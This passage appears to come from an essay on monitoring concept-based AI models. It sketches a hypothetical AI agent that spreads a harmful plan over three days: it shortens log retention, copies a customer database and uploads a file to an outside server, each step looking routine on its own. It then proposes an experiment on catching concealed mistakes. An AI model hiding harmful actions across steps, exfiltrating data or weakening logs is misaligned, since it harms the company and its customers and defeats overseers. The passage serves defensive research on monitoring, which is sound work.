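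A plan may also be spread over many steps. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software, has access to a company's computers. On Monday it changes how long the system keeps its logs, on Tuesday it backs up a customer database, and on Wednesday it uploads a file to an outside server. The named concepts at each step might be "system administration", "data storage" and "file transfer", which are all normal on their own even though the steps are harmful in combination.

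A monitor could search the concepts from all three days for suspicious patterns, such as concepts for customer records being active during an upload that was supposed to contain only software. But the commands would probably be more informative, because they show exactly what the agent changed, copied and sent. The concepts would be worth monitoring only if they revealed something the commands didn't, such as an aim the agent never wrote down.

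There seems to be no published test of a concept-based model as a long-running agent. Guide Labs' safety evaluation and Sun and colleagues' chatbot test both measured responses to individual prompts. Steerling-8B may also be too weak for a realistic test, since an agent that can't reliably write short programs is unlikely to carry out a complicated plan. A first experiment could use simpler tasks in which the model could conceal a mistake over several steps. One group of monitors would see only the model's messages and actions, while another would also see its concepts. The researchers would then compare how many concealed mistakes each group caught at the same rate of false alarms.
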